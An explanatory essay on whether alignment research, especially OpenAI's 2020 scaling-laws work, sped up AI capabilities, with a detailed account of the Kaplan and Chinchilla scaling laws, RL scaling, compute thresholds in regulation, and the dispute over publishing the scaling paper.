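# Scaling Laws, the AI Boom, and Whether Alignment Research Can Avoid Advancing Capabilities

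## What counts as alignment work and what counts as capabilities work

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Capabilities research expands what AI systems can do or makes them cheaper to build. Many people who took up alignment research in the 2010s feared that very capable AI with the wrong goals could do enormous harm. Some then went to work at the companies that build the most capable systems, chiefly OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and some of their work there made AI more capable.

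The best-known case is the research on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Researchers from a safety team at OpenAI published such formulas in 2020 and showed that larger training runs bring predictable gains. AI companies have since raised their spending on computing many times over, and people in the field disagree about how much the safety researchers contributed to that increase. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

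### Some terms from the building of language models

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets those values by having the model repeatedly predict text from a huge collection of writing. Fine-tuning then trains the model much more briefly on selected examples or ratings, which shapes how it uses what it has already learned. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of fine-tuning, people choose between pairs of outputs, and the model then trains on a reward learned from their choices.

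Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Developers pay for the chips and electricity that supply it, so it is also a rough measure of cost. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

Geoffrey Irving, who has led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, has short timelines, or estimates of how long AI will take to reach a given level. In August 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, though he hopes it takes longer.

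### How one result can be both

Suppose a tenant pastes her lease into a language model and asks for the five clauses most likely to cost her money. A model that has only been pretrained has learned just to continue text, so it may well write another page of the lease. After its developers fine-tune it on human feedback, it lists five clauses. The fine-tuning is alignment work in that the model now does what its user intended, but it also gives the company a product to sell.

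Alignment research is defined by the researchers' aim and capabilities research by the work's effect on AI systems, so the same work can be both. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a practical guide for researchers, lists instruction following and RLHF as topics in both fields, and gives RLHF as the most prominent example of alignment work that also improves capabilities. The guide opens by disputing the common picture of an "alignment tax", meaning performance or money that developers give up to make a system aligned. There is no such tax in the tenant's case, because the aligned model is the one she would pay for.

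Some safety researchers have tried to separate alignment work from capabilities work by auditing their own papers. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialised human feedback, includes a completed checklist on how the work affects general capabilities. The checklist lists "executing clear instructions" as a general capability, alongside reasoning, planning and helpfulness, so the lease example would count as capabilities work. The researchers conceded that better reward modelling, which they pursued for safety, might improve other capabilities too. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents a way to read and adjust a network's internal states, includes the same checklist. Its researchers answered that the method does not broadly improve general capabilities, because it only nudges the model's behaviour and leaves the underlying model fixed.

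That answer depends on a narrow definition of capability. If a capability is whatever the network learned in pretraining, nudging adds nothing, and the fine-tuning in the lease example probably adds little. But if it is what a person can get out of the system, nudging may add a great deal. The second definition usually matters more for the speed of AI development, since customers pay for what they can use and investors follow the customers.

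### Differential progress, and when a side effect matters

A capabilities externality is a speed-up in AI capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term and gives truthfulness as an example. One way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate, and accuracy is useful for nearly everything. The paper therefore recommends the more specific targets of honesty and calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

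Most safety researchers never expected to eliminate such side effects. Many planned for differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than capabilities while accepting some capability gains. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* describes this as improving the ratio of safety to capabilities, and suggests that more cautious researchers avoid general capability gains altogether. Ngo, who summarises the alignment community's plan in similar terms, thinks it began as a background consideration. He thinks it became important only after effective altruism, a movement that tries to pick the most beneficial actions by estimating their consequences, had become influential in the field. He doubts that the plan ever did much to guide the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations.

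A favourable ratio is not enough to make a project worthwhile. If dangerous AI is *T* years away and safety researchers produce *r* useful results a year, they will have *rT* results when it arrives. A project that adds *b* results and brings the date forward by *d* years changes the total to *r*(*T* − *d*) + *b*, which is an improvement only if *b* is larger than *rd*. For example, if researchers produce 20 results a year and the project brings the date forward by three months, it has to yield more than five results to increase the total.

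The sum treats all results as interchangeable, but some depend on calendar time. Theoretical work in which each step builds on the one before can take years, and hiring more people does not shorten it by much. Laws and treaties also take time. On the other hand, some years are more productive than others. A speed-up that removes an early year, when researchers had only weak models to study, loses less than one that removes the last year before the dangerous point.

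This calculation also depends on faster progress being harmful, either in itself or because it takes time that safety work needs. If faster progress isn't harmful, a capabilities externality is no reason to hold back, and anyone who mainly wants the benefits of AI sooner will see it as a bonus. Some people close to the field think this way. In the comments on an earlier post in Ngo's series, one participant said that she was not against capabilities and was sceptical of the distinction as people currently draw it.

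Researchers also disagree about how badly safety research needs the time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher, left his safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough and saw no point in more speculative alignment work. The same article says that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. Under Dalrymple's new estimate, losing a year of safety research matters much less than it did under his old one, but a 5% risk of extinction is still high enough for the time to matter.

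Others see the shortage as acute. In its launch statement, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the new alignment organisation Sequent called it unclear whether alignment is on track to be ready in time for superintelligence. Sequent was then hoping to raise $100–150 million for alignment research, so it had an interest in saying so. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right moment to slow down is now, or really some time ago. He granted that stronger models do more things better and that a slowdown would give some of this up, but he would still rather have the time.

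### What would have happened anyway

Suppose faster AI progress is bad and a safety team publishes a result that speeds it up. How much blame the team deserves depends on the counterfactual impact of publishing, the difference between the world with the publication and the world without it. That impact depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would soon have done the same work.

If a team publishes a result in January 2021 that another team would otherwise have published in January 2022, the first team's counterfactual impact is whatever follows from having the result a year early. This often advances the field by less than a year, because other things, such as the supply of chips, may also be holding it back. It can also advance the field by more than a year, for instance if the early result persuades an investor to pay for a data centre that would otherwise not have been built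 for a long time.

Replaceability applies to the benefits too. If another team would also have found the result's safety value in January 2022, the first team can claim only a year's worth of that value. It cannot reasonably discount the harm because others were close behind and then take full credit for the good. Irving applied the idea to safety jobs, telling 80,000 Hours that if a safety researcher leaves a laboratory, the laboratory will probably "pick up the slack" to some degree. He meant this as a reason to leave and join a government, but it is equally a reason to doubt that any one safety researcher at a laboratory is adding very much.

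The argument that someone else would publish anyway goes wrong when everyone uses it. Suppose four teams all worry about AI, and each publishes because the other three would. Each is right about the others and concludes that its own impact is small. Yet if all four had held back, the result might have come years later, so together they are responsible for much more than the sum of their four estimates. Ngo thinks something like this happened among the leading companies, where the "someone else" whom safety-minded researchers expected to do the work was mostly other safety-minded researchers reasoning the same way. So it makes sense to estimate the impact of everyone who shares a team's reasons for publishing, as well as the impact of the team itself.

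One commenter on Ngo's series said it is easy to point out that alignment research accelerated capabilities, but asked what the ratio would look like if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research at all. Nobody can rerun the decade to find out, so the usable evidence is indirect. Historians can look at whether rival teams had drafts or running experiments at the time, how soon similar results appeared, and what the people who set budgets were reading.

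### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments about safety research and the AI boom tend to run together three claims:

1. Some alignment work speeds up capabilities.
2. Research on scaling laws in particular drove the boom.
3. At laboratories that build frontier models, alignment work and capabilities work cannot be separated.

One well-documented case of developers adopting a method from safety research that made models more useful or cheaper is enough to establish that some alignment work speeds up capabilities. Few people in the field deny that such cases exist. They don't establish how large the overall speed-up is, though, and a person can accept that it happens and still think that safety work has done far more good than harm.

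Showing that scaling laws caused the boom takes much more evidence. It would require records of executives or investors who committed money because of the formulas, and some reason to think they would not have done so otherwise. Other explanations also have to be considered, such as cheaper chips, the models' visible abilities and the success of a single product. Even Ngo, one of the field's most severe critics, does not put scaling laws first. He credits the paper with alerting academic researchers to the plausibility of human-level AI, but says he has no strong sense of what to infer from its release, and he uses his strongest language about the launch of ChatGPT.

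The claim about laboratories is the hardest to establish because it uses the word "cannot". A single sustained line of work at such a laboratory that helped safety but not capabilities would refute it in its strict form, however many other projects advanced both. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, gives some reason to think that such separation is possible. It describes safety as a set of research goals that measurement can separate from general capabilities, and points to methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable overall. But it also found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would be unrelated to general capabilities, which is a problem for researchers who have to choose a project before knowing the outcome.

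On a looser reading, safety teams contribute to capabilities work by helping their employers, even if their research results may be separable from it. Whatever it publishes, a safety team improves its employer's reputation, helps it recruit and makes its products fit to release. Testing this would require looking at hiring, funding and launch decisions, and the papers would be of little help.

Irving explained his decision to join the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) in *Why I joined AISI*, which the institute published on 3 October 2024. He wrote that technical safety work in laboratories "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI." He had hoped that the safety benefits would outweigh the risks of faster progress. He still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to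 live in day to day" and was relieved to be doing work that he was confident was good overall.

Irving's statement deserves weight because he had run such teams at two of the leading companies and was speaking about his own past work. But it is very general: he named no project and did not estimate the speed-up. The post was also partly a recruitment notice for the institute. His statement supports the claim that some alignment work speeds up capabilities, and suggests that this was a normal part of the job at the laboratories. He did not say that the two can never be separated, and he was far from calling the work a mistake.

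When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he would want to do fitted better inside an AI company, where researchers have the newest models and the most compute. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026) he calls this "a bad take". He writes that some work is easiest inside a company, such as experiments that need reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the internals of a frontier model, but that people who work there easily come to think this is the important work. If he is right, much alignment research could be done elsewhere, even if alignment and capabilities work turn out to be inseparable at AI companies.

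## What the scaling laws say and how a laboratory uses them

OpenAI derived the scaling laws it published in January 2020 from a large number of mostly small experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network) and measured how well each one predicted text excluded from its training. The error fell so regularly with size that a short formula fitted most of the results closely.

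### The experiments of 2020

The training text contained 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 20 million documents, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers varied the number of parameters, the amount of training text (from 22 million tokens to nearly the full set) and the shape of the network, for example whether it had many narrow layers or a few wide ones. Nearly all the models were Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

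Their measure of error was the cross-entropy loss. At each point in a test passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over the passage, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 5% would have a loss of about 3.0, and one that always gave it 22% would have a loss of about 1.5.

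The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. Scale mattered a great deal, and three formulas describe how:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters (excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers), *D* the number of tokens in the training text and *C* the compute, assuming it is spent on a model of the best size. Each formula applies when the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance. The fitted constants are *N*c = 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters, *D*c = 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens and *C*c = 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations). Their values depend on how one splits text into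 tokens and have no deeper meaning. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first formula gives a loss of about 2.3.

The exponents carry the practical message, because they fix how much loss falls when a developer spends more.

| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
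| Training text | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

Multiplying the compute *C* by 10 multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, which is 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Halving the loss requires doubling the compute 20 times (1/0.05 = 20), which multiplies the compute by 2²⁰, or a little over a million.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing budget. Their answer was to spend most of it on size: with ten times the compute, train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much text. That looks odd, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because training text has the larger exponent in the table. The explanation is in the fitted learning curves, which add two terms:

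$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

*S* is the number of times training adjusts the parameters, and *S*c is about 2,100. The second term has ten times the exponent of the first, so it shrinks much faster, falling to about 0.03 after 210,000 adjustments. On this fit, most of the improvement from training comes early. It therefore takes less compute to reach a given loss by training a bigger model and stopping while its loss is still about 10% above the level at which it would settle.

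Nobody had a theory that explained the scaling laws, and the researchers admitted this. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls it unclear why the loss follows a power law. The laws are curves fitted to data, so it is hard to know how far beyond that data to trust them. Kaplan and colleagues knew that theirs had to fail somewhere, because the compute formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the training text could support. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, and thought that point was many orders of magnitude away. By 2021 DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher with about two-thirds of that much compute.

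### What earlier studies had already shown

Much of the basic finding was published before OpenAI's paper, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu. They used about 50 years of processor time to train models on larger and larger portions of a dataset in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponents for language models were about 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.095 that OpenAI later reported. Changing the design of the network moved the curve up or down but did not change its slope. They also proposed using such curves to estimate how much compute a given accuracy would take.

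*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019) appeared in September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper, and gave a single formula for how error depends on model size and data. The formula adds a term that shrinks as the model grows, a term that shrinks as the data grow, and a constant for the error that remains however large both become. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a version of it to small models, with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data. They then predicted the full-size results on a standard image set and a standard text set with relative errors under 5%. But their largest language model had only 41 million parameters.

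Kaplan and colleagues cited this work and called the Baidu line of research perhaps the closest to their own. They added the law for compute, a rule for dividing a budget, and a far wider range of model sizes. Their rule contradicted Baidu's results, which implied that training text should grow faster than the model. The claim that bigger models and more data bring predictable gains was already two years old when the OpenAI paper appeared, so any special influence of the paper must come from its additions or from who read it.

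### The Chinchilla correction

Developers largely followed the advice to favour size. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens. A team at DeepMind then found that this wasted compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula:

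$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

This formula has the same form as the 2019 one. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. The two exponents are close together, so the way to lower the loss with the least compute is to increase model size and training text at about the same rate. Two other methods, which do not use the formula, gave nearly the same answer. In practice, this means about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter.

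A laboratory can use the rule to work out the model size and the amount of data for a given compute budget. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so *C* is about 6*ND*. If *D* is 20*N*, then *C* is about 120*N*². Gopher's budget was 5.76 × 10²³ operations. Dividing by 120 and taking the square root gives about 69 billion parameters, and 20 times that is about 1.4 trillion tokens.

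DeepMind trained almost exactly that model, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and called it Chinchilla. It correctly answered 67.6% of MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it was cheaper to run.

OpenAI's rule was wrong partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues handled the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers normally lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for runs of every length and took the results of shorter runs from partway through longer ones. A run that stops before the rate has come down does worse than one whose schedule matches its length, so their figures understated how well shorter runs could do, which distorted their estimate of the trade-off between training text and model size.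 Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's, and the curve bends slightly as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model by each rule, with 10²¹ operations per model. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model outperformed the 4.7-billion-parameter model that OpenAI's rule recommended.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed DeepMind's data, disputes the error margins on the corrected law's fitted formula, which were implausibly narrow. DeepMind's paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that links compute to the best model size. The 20-to-1 rule holds up fairly well despite this, because DeepMind's other two methods also support it.

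### From small runs to a large budget

A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it has to choose the model's size and the amount of text beforehand. In one of DeepMind's methods for making this choice, the team picked nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each budget it trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that every run used the same amount of compute. Plotted against model size, the final losses at each budget form a valley, and the lowest point marks the best size for that budget. Smaller models lack capacity, and larger ones get too little text.

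The best model sizes for the nine budgets lie near a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. The researchers extended the line to Gopher's budget, nearly 200 times the largest budget they had tested, and read off the size of the model to build. One run at the largest test budget takes about half a percent of the compute of the final run, so even a few dozen such runs use much less compute than a badly sized final model would waste.

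Next, the developer adjusts the answer for practical reasons. DeepMind's three methods pointed to between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind chose the upper end. The 20-to-1 rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use may therefore prefer a smaller model, because every answer will cost less. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model at 0.6 times the best size needs only about 20% more training compute to reach the same loss.

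A laboratory can use the same fit to support a request for money. DeepMind's formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and about 1.87 for a model trained with ten times the compute, so a research lead can predict the next run's loss before anyone pays for it. Researchers can also use the fit to catch faults. When Baidu's language models began to drift above the expected line, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor settings, and changing them closed much of the gap.

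All this depends on a long extrapolation from small runs. DeepMind could check it against only two large models, Chinchilla and Gopher, and had no tests at intermediate scales. The check supported the extrapolation, but Hoffmann and colleagues warned that, because of the bend in the curve, they might still be overestimating the best model size for large budgets.

### Are the returns poor?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argues that needing a million times the compute to halve the loss is, in one sense, a very poor return. His essay *The Scaling Paradox*, published in January 2025 and available from the research institute Forethought, defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. The compute a developer needs then rises with the 20th power of accuracy. He says this is hard to see in the usual charts because both axes are logarithmic and cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner.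 Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew with the 20th power of anything. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, by about a factor of three each year on an estimate he cites, but he argues that they don't change how steeply it rises with accuracy. Baidu's finding about network designs is consistent with this.

The main reply is that loss is a poor guide to usefulness, and a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in skill. Kaplan and colleagues made this point with the slogan "more is different". They compared loss to an economy, whose smooth growth does not show which inventions produced it.

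A comparison of Chinchilla and Gopher shows that a reduction in loss of a few percent can be well worth having. Chinchilla's loss on one large sample of web pages was only about 3.5% lower than Gopher's, but it gave wrong answers to 32.4% of MMLU questions, compared with Gopher's 40.0%, which is about a fifth fewer mistakes. This is a single comparison, and the two models differed in a few minor ways besides size and training text. The gains were also uneven, since Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

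Half the loss is also a problematic target because, on DeepMind's formula, half of Chinchilla's loss is below the floor of 1.69, which no amount of spending can get past. It makes more sense to measure how far a model's loss is above the floor, and Kaplan and colleagues suggested a measure of this kind. With DeepMind's constants, ten times the compute reduces that distance by about 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute, which is expensive but something a rich company can afford.

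Ord's complaint concerns progress per dollar, and he does not claim that scaling failed. He thinks its early supporters were impressed because compute could still grow enormously before it became unaffordable, and because the possible benefits were so large. The writer Gwern makes a related point in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, arguing that returns have always diminished and that "diminishing returns" should mean doing worse than the known power laws predict. Ord seems right about the cost of a given fall in loss, but its value depends on which skills come with it and who will pay for them, and the formulas include neither.

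### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

The 2020 and 2022 scaling laws describe pretraining. Developers have since put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. They also use more compute when running a model, by having it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

Reinforcement learning seems to follow a different kind of curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) measured the share of held-out problems that a model solved and found that an S-shaped curve fitted much more reliably than a power law:

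$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^k}$$

*R* is the success rate, *R*₀ the rate at the start and *R*max the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *k* sets the steepness. Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and *k* is 1. It reaches 40% at *C*mid and 56% with ten times as much compute. Another tenfold increase adds less than four percentage points. A power law either has no such limit or is limited only by the floor on loss set by the text itself.

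Most developers may never see the flat part of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that it usually appears far beyond the compute available to most training runs. Until then, a simpler rule in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points works about as well. Both curves fitted the existing results almost perfectly, but in mathematics their forecasts were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute used for those results, and they were less steady for coding and planning. DeepMind, by contrast, had extrapolated its pretraining law nearly 200-fold. A laboratory therefore has weaker grounds for a much larger reinforcement learning run than for a larger pretraining run.

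Ord is more pessimistic. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025) he argues that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly poorly and that most of its gains come from teaching models to use longer chains of thought. If so, much of the improvement requires the company to pay for extra computation on every question. He expected this to slow progress and lengthen timelines. The extra cost may not last, however, because a developer can collect the good answers a model reaches after long thought and train the next model to produce them more directly. Comparing published models cannot settle how well this works, because the models usually differ in several ways at once.

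Letting a model think for longer is also expensive. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, it published a chart in which accuracy on competition mathematics rose in a straight line against compute. The compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by a fixed factor. Ord warns in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that charts of this type can be highly misleading. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that such costs probably rule out widespread use. It adds that they would matter much less if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, but leaves open whether this is the case.

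### Forecasts and thresholds

Scaling laws appeal to people worried about dangerous AI because they offer advance warning. A forecaster starts with an estimate of how fast training compute is growing. Ord cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that it grows fourfold each year, and at that rate a 90-fold increase takes a little over three years. By DeepMind's formula, that increase would halve the gap between the loss and its floor. The forecaster then looks at which tasks existing models can do at which loss, and extends that pattern to estimate roughly when models will gain a particular ability. This lets a safety team build tests for the ability before any model has it.

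Predicting a model's abilities from its loss is the weak step. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted how well the best model would do on MMLU. Their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Gopher passed the first figure within months, and in March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla had passed the second. Chinchilla used no more compute than Gopher. Its gain came from using the same compute better, so even a perfect forecast of compute would have missed it. Forecasts based on scaling laws assume that methods stay the same, so any warning they provide comes too late when methods improve.

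Governments have used the laws more simply, to pick out the few models that deserve close attention. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that training compute suits this purpose because it roughly predicts ability and depends on scarce chips and energy that regulators can track. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 17 times Chinchilla's budget. A United States executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

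These thresholds work less well when ability comes from somewhere other than pretraining. The AI Act counts the "cumulative compute used for training", and Caputo doubts that this wording covers what makes reasoning models capable unless lawyers interpret it quite broadly. Two companies could report the same training compute, but the one that let its model reason for longer could have the more dangerous system.

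Advance warning also has a downside for safety, because it is useful to everyone who can read it. A safety team can use a scaling curve to judge when a dangerous ability might arrive, and a company can use the same curve to judge how much compute it would have to buy to get there first. Researchers could have shared the forecasts privately with governments and left the formulas unpublished, but Baidu had already published the basic pattern in 2017.

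## From the scaling laws to the AI boom

OpenAI's scaling-law research began partly as an attempt to get advance warning of what AI would be able to do. Dario Amodei, who ran a safety team at OpenAI, led the research and later left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei agreed with Chris Olah's recollection that the scaling work belonged to this team, which thought forecasting AI trends would get people to take both the team and the problem of safety seriously.

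People who blame this work for the AI boom tend to treat three acts as one: Amodei's team discovered the scaling laws, OpenAI used them to plan a far larger model, and OpenAI published them in January 2020. A laboratory can discover a scaling law without using it, or use it without publishing it, so blaming each act for the boom requires separate evidence.

### Why a safety team wanted larger models

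Forecasting was an established line of work at OpenAI. Its Foresight team produced *AI and Compute*, which measured how fast the compute used in the largest training runs had grown, and *AI and Efficiency*, which measured how fast better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given result. Danny Hernandez, who worked on both, hoped that measuring the inputs to AI progress would make debates about AI's future less abstract.

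A forecaster can do most of this with small models, but Amodei's other reason for scaling required large ones. In the founders' conversation he said that the existing models "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of." He had made a similar argument in 2019 to the journalist Karen Hao, who reports in *Empire of AI* that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences." Geoffrey Irving, who worked with him, likewise says in *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book on DeepMind, that they had struggled to get language models to obey instructions and decided to "just make the language models stronger."

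The 2019 remark is useful evidence because it predates both GPT-3 and Anthropic, so Amodei cannot have made up the argument later to excuse a race that had already started. The argument may still have been only one of his reasons. Richard Ngo, who quotes both books in *What just happened?*, believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

The models may also not have had to be as large as the argument implied. OpenAI's raters later preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it. The smaller model had slightly fewer parameters than GPT-2.

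Amodei believed in scale before his team had fitted any formulas. Around 2018 he wrote a long, unreleased document arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. Not all of his safety colleagues shared his enthusiasm. Mallaby counts Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, among those who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported the scale-up of GPT-2. Irving did support it. It is therefore a simplification to say that the safety team wanted bigger models, although Amodei, who led the team, certainly did.

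### What OpenAI did with the laws

The first GPT model was mainly Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever's project. According to Ngo, Amodei pushed for the step up to GPT-2 and then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 processors. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and took 3,640 petaflop-days of compute to train, roughly 70 times as much. Gwern put the cost at about $5 million in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 and its implications.

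An increase of that size is a gamble if nobody knows whether the returns will continue. The largest model behind the 2020 formulas had only 1.5 billion parameters. Extended to GPT-3, the compute formula predicts that 70 times the compute will lower the loss by about a fifth, and GPT-3's loss stayed close to the trend. This surprised even Gwern, who had read the scaling papers. He had thought that the curves were already starting to bend and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. If a reader that sympathetic had doubts, a laboratory that lacked the formulas or did not trust them would have found it harder to approve the run.

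That is a good reason to think the discovery mattered inside OpenAI, but how much is less clear, because the company's leaders already believed in scaling. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, says OpenAI started with a "religious level belief" that deep learning gets better with scale, and that the scaling results came afterwards. "At some point you have to just look at the scaling laws," he said, and keep going. By his account, the laws confirmed a plan OpenAI already had. They probably made the company bolder. Without them, it might have scaled up in smaller steps and checked the result each time. That could have delayed it by several months, perhaps a year, but it would very likely have kept scaling.

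The formulas also failed to predict what made GPT-3 interesting. A user could put a few examples of a task in the prompt, such as translation, arithmetic or unscrambling anagrams, and the model would continue the pattern without further training. GPT-2 had shown little of this ability. Gwern calls it unpredicted and says the standard test results gave hardly any hint of how inventive GPT-3's writing was.

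### The dispute over publication

In the first version of his post, Ngo contrasted Amodei with people who had kept quiet about ideas that might speed up AI. He wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even a paper as "directly acceleratory" as the scaling laws paper. Commenters objected. One said that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months and that readers could confirm this by searching for "Foresight". The objections also included a report, heard some years earlier from a "well-placed source", that Amodei had opposed publication.

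Ngo then conceded that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's roles as team leader and senior author of the paper. He retracted the charge. He was still puzzled about how a paper could be published against the wishes of the person leading the work, and he suspected that the source had been too charitable.

Hao's first long report on OpenAI, MIT Technology Review's *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI’s bid to save the world*, probably records the delay. It appeared in February 2020, within weeks of the scaling paper, and describes a company losing its founding ideals under fierce competition. *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (The Next Web, 2020) says that Hao spent three days at the office and found a gap between what OpenAI claimed and how it worked in private. A company like that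 has a commercial reason to keep a valuable result to itself, so even a delay of the full six months would not show that anyone at OpenAI was worried about speeding up AI.

The claim that Amodei opposed publication is much weaker evidence because a commenter relayed it from an unnamed source. It also leaves out his reasons. He might have feared a race or wanted to stay ahead in one. Ngo was right to withdraw an accusation that rested on the author list, but the replies do not establish that Amodei showed restraint.

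A six-month delay would mean that OpenAI had the main results by about the middle of 2019. In the meantime, it kept building larger models. This kind of secrecy slows down competitors without slowing the laboratory that keeps the secret.

### What publication gave other laboratories

Publishing the formulas probably made less difference than the argument over them suggests. The GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, four months after the scaling paper, included a chart showing the same trend continuing for several more orders of magnitude. Anyone who had missed the scaling paper could learn its main lesson there. OpenAI would have had to hold back both papers to keep that lesson from competitors for longer.

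In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how OpenAI controlled access to its models, Shevlane reports that some researchers worried about advanced AI criticised the decision to publish the GPT-3 paper and the related work on scaling laws. OpenAI was much more careful with the model itself. It kept GPT-3 on its own machines and let customers use it only through an online interface, where staff could monitor what they produced and cut them off. It also set usage quotas, and by default the interface returned only five of the model's predictions for each word, presumably to stop customers from training a copy on its outputs.

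Shevlane explains the difference by distinguishing information from tools. A company can withdraw access to a tool, but it cannot make people forget what they have read. OpenAI's precautions therefore worked fairly well against spammers and others who wanted to misuse GPT-3, but they could not stop a rival with a few million dollars from reading the paper and building its own model.

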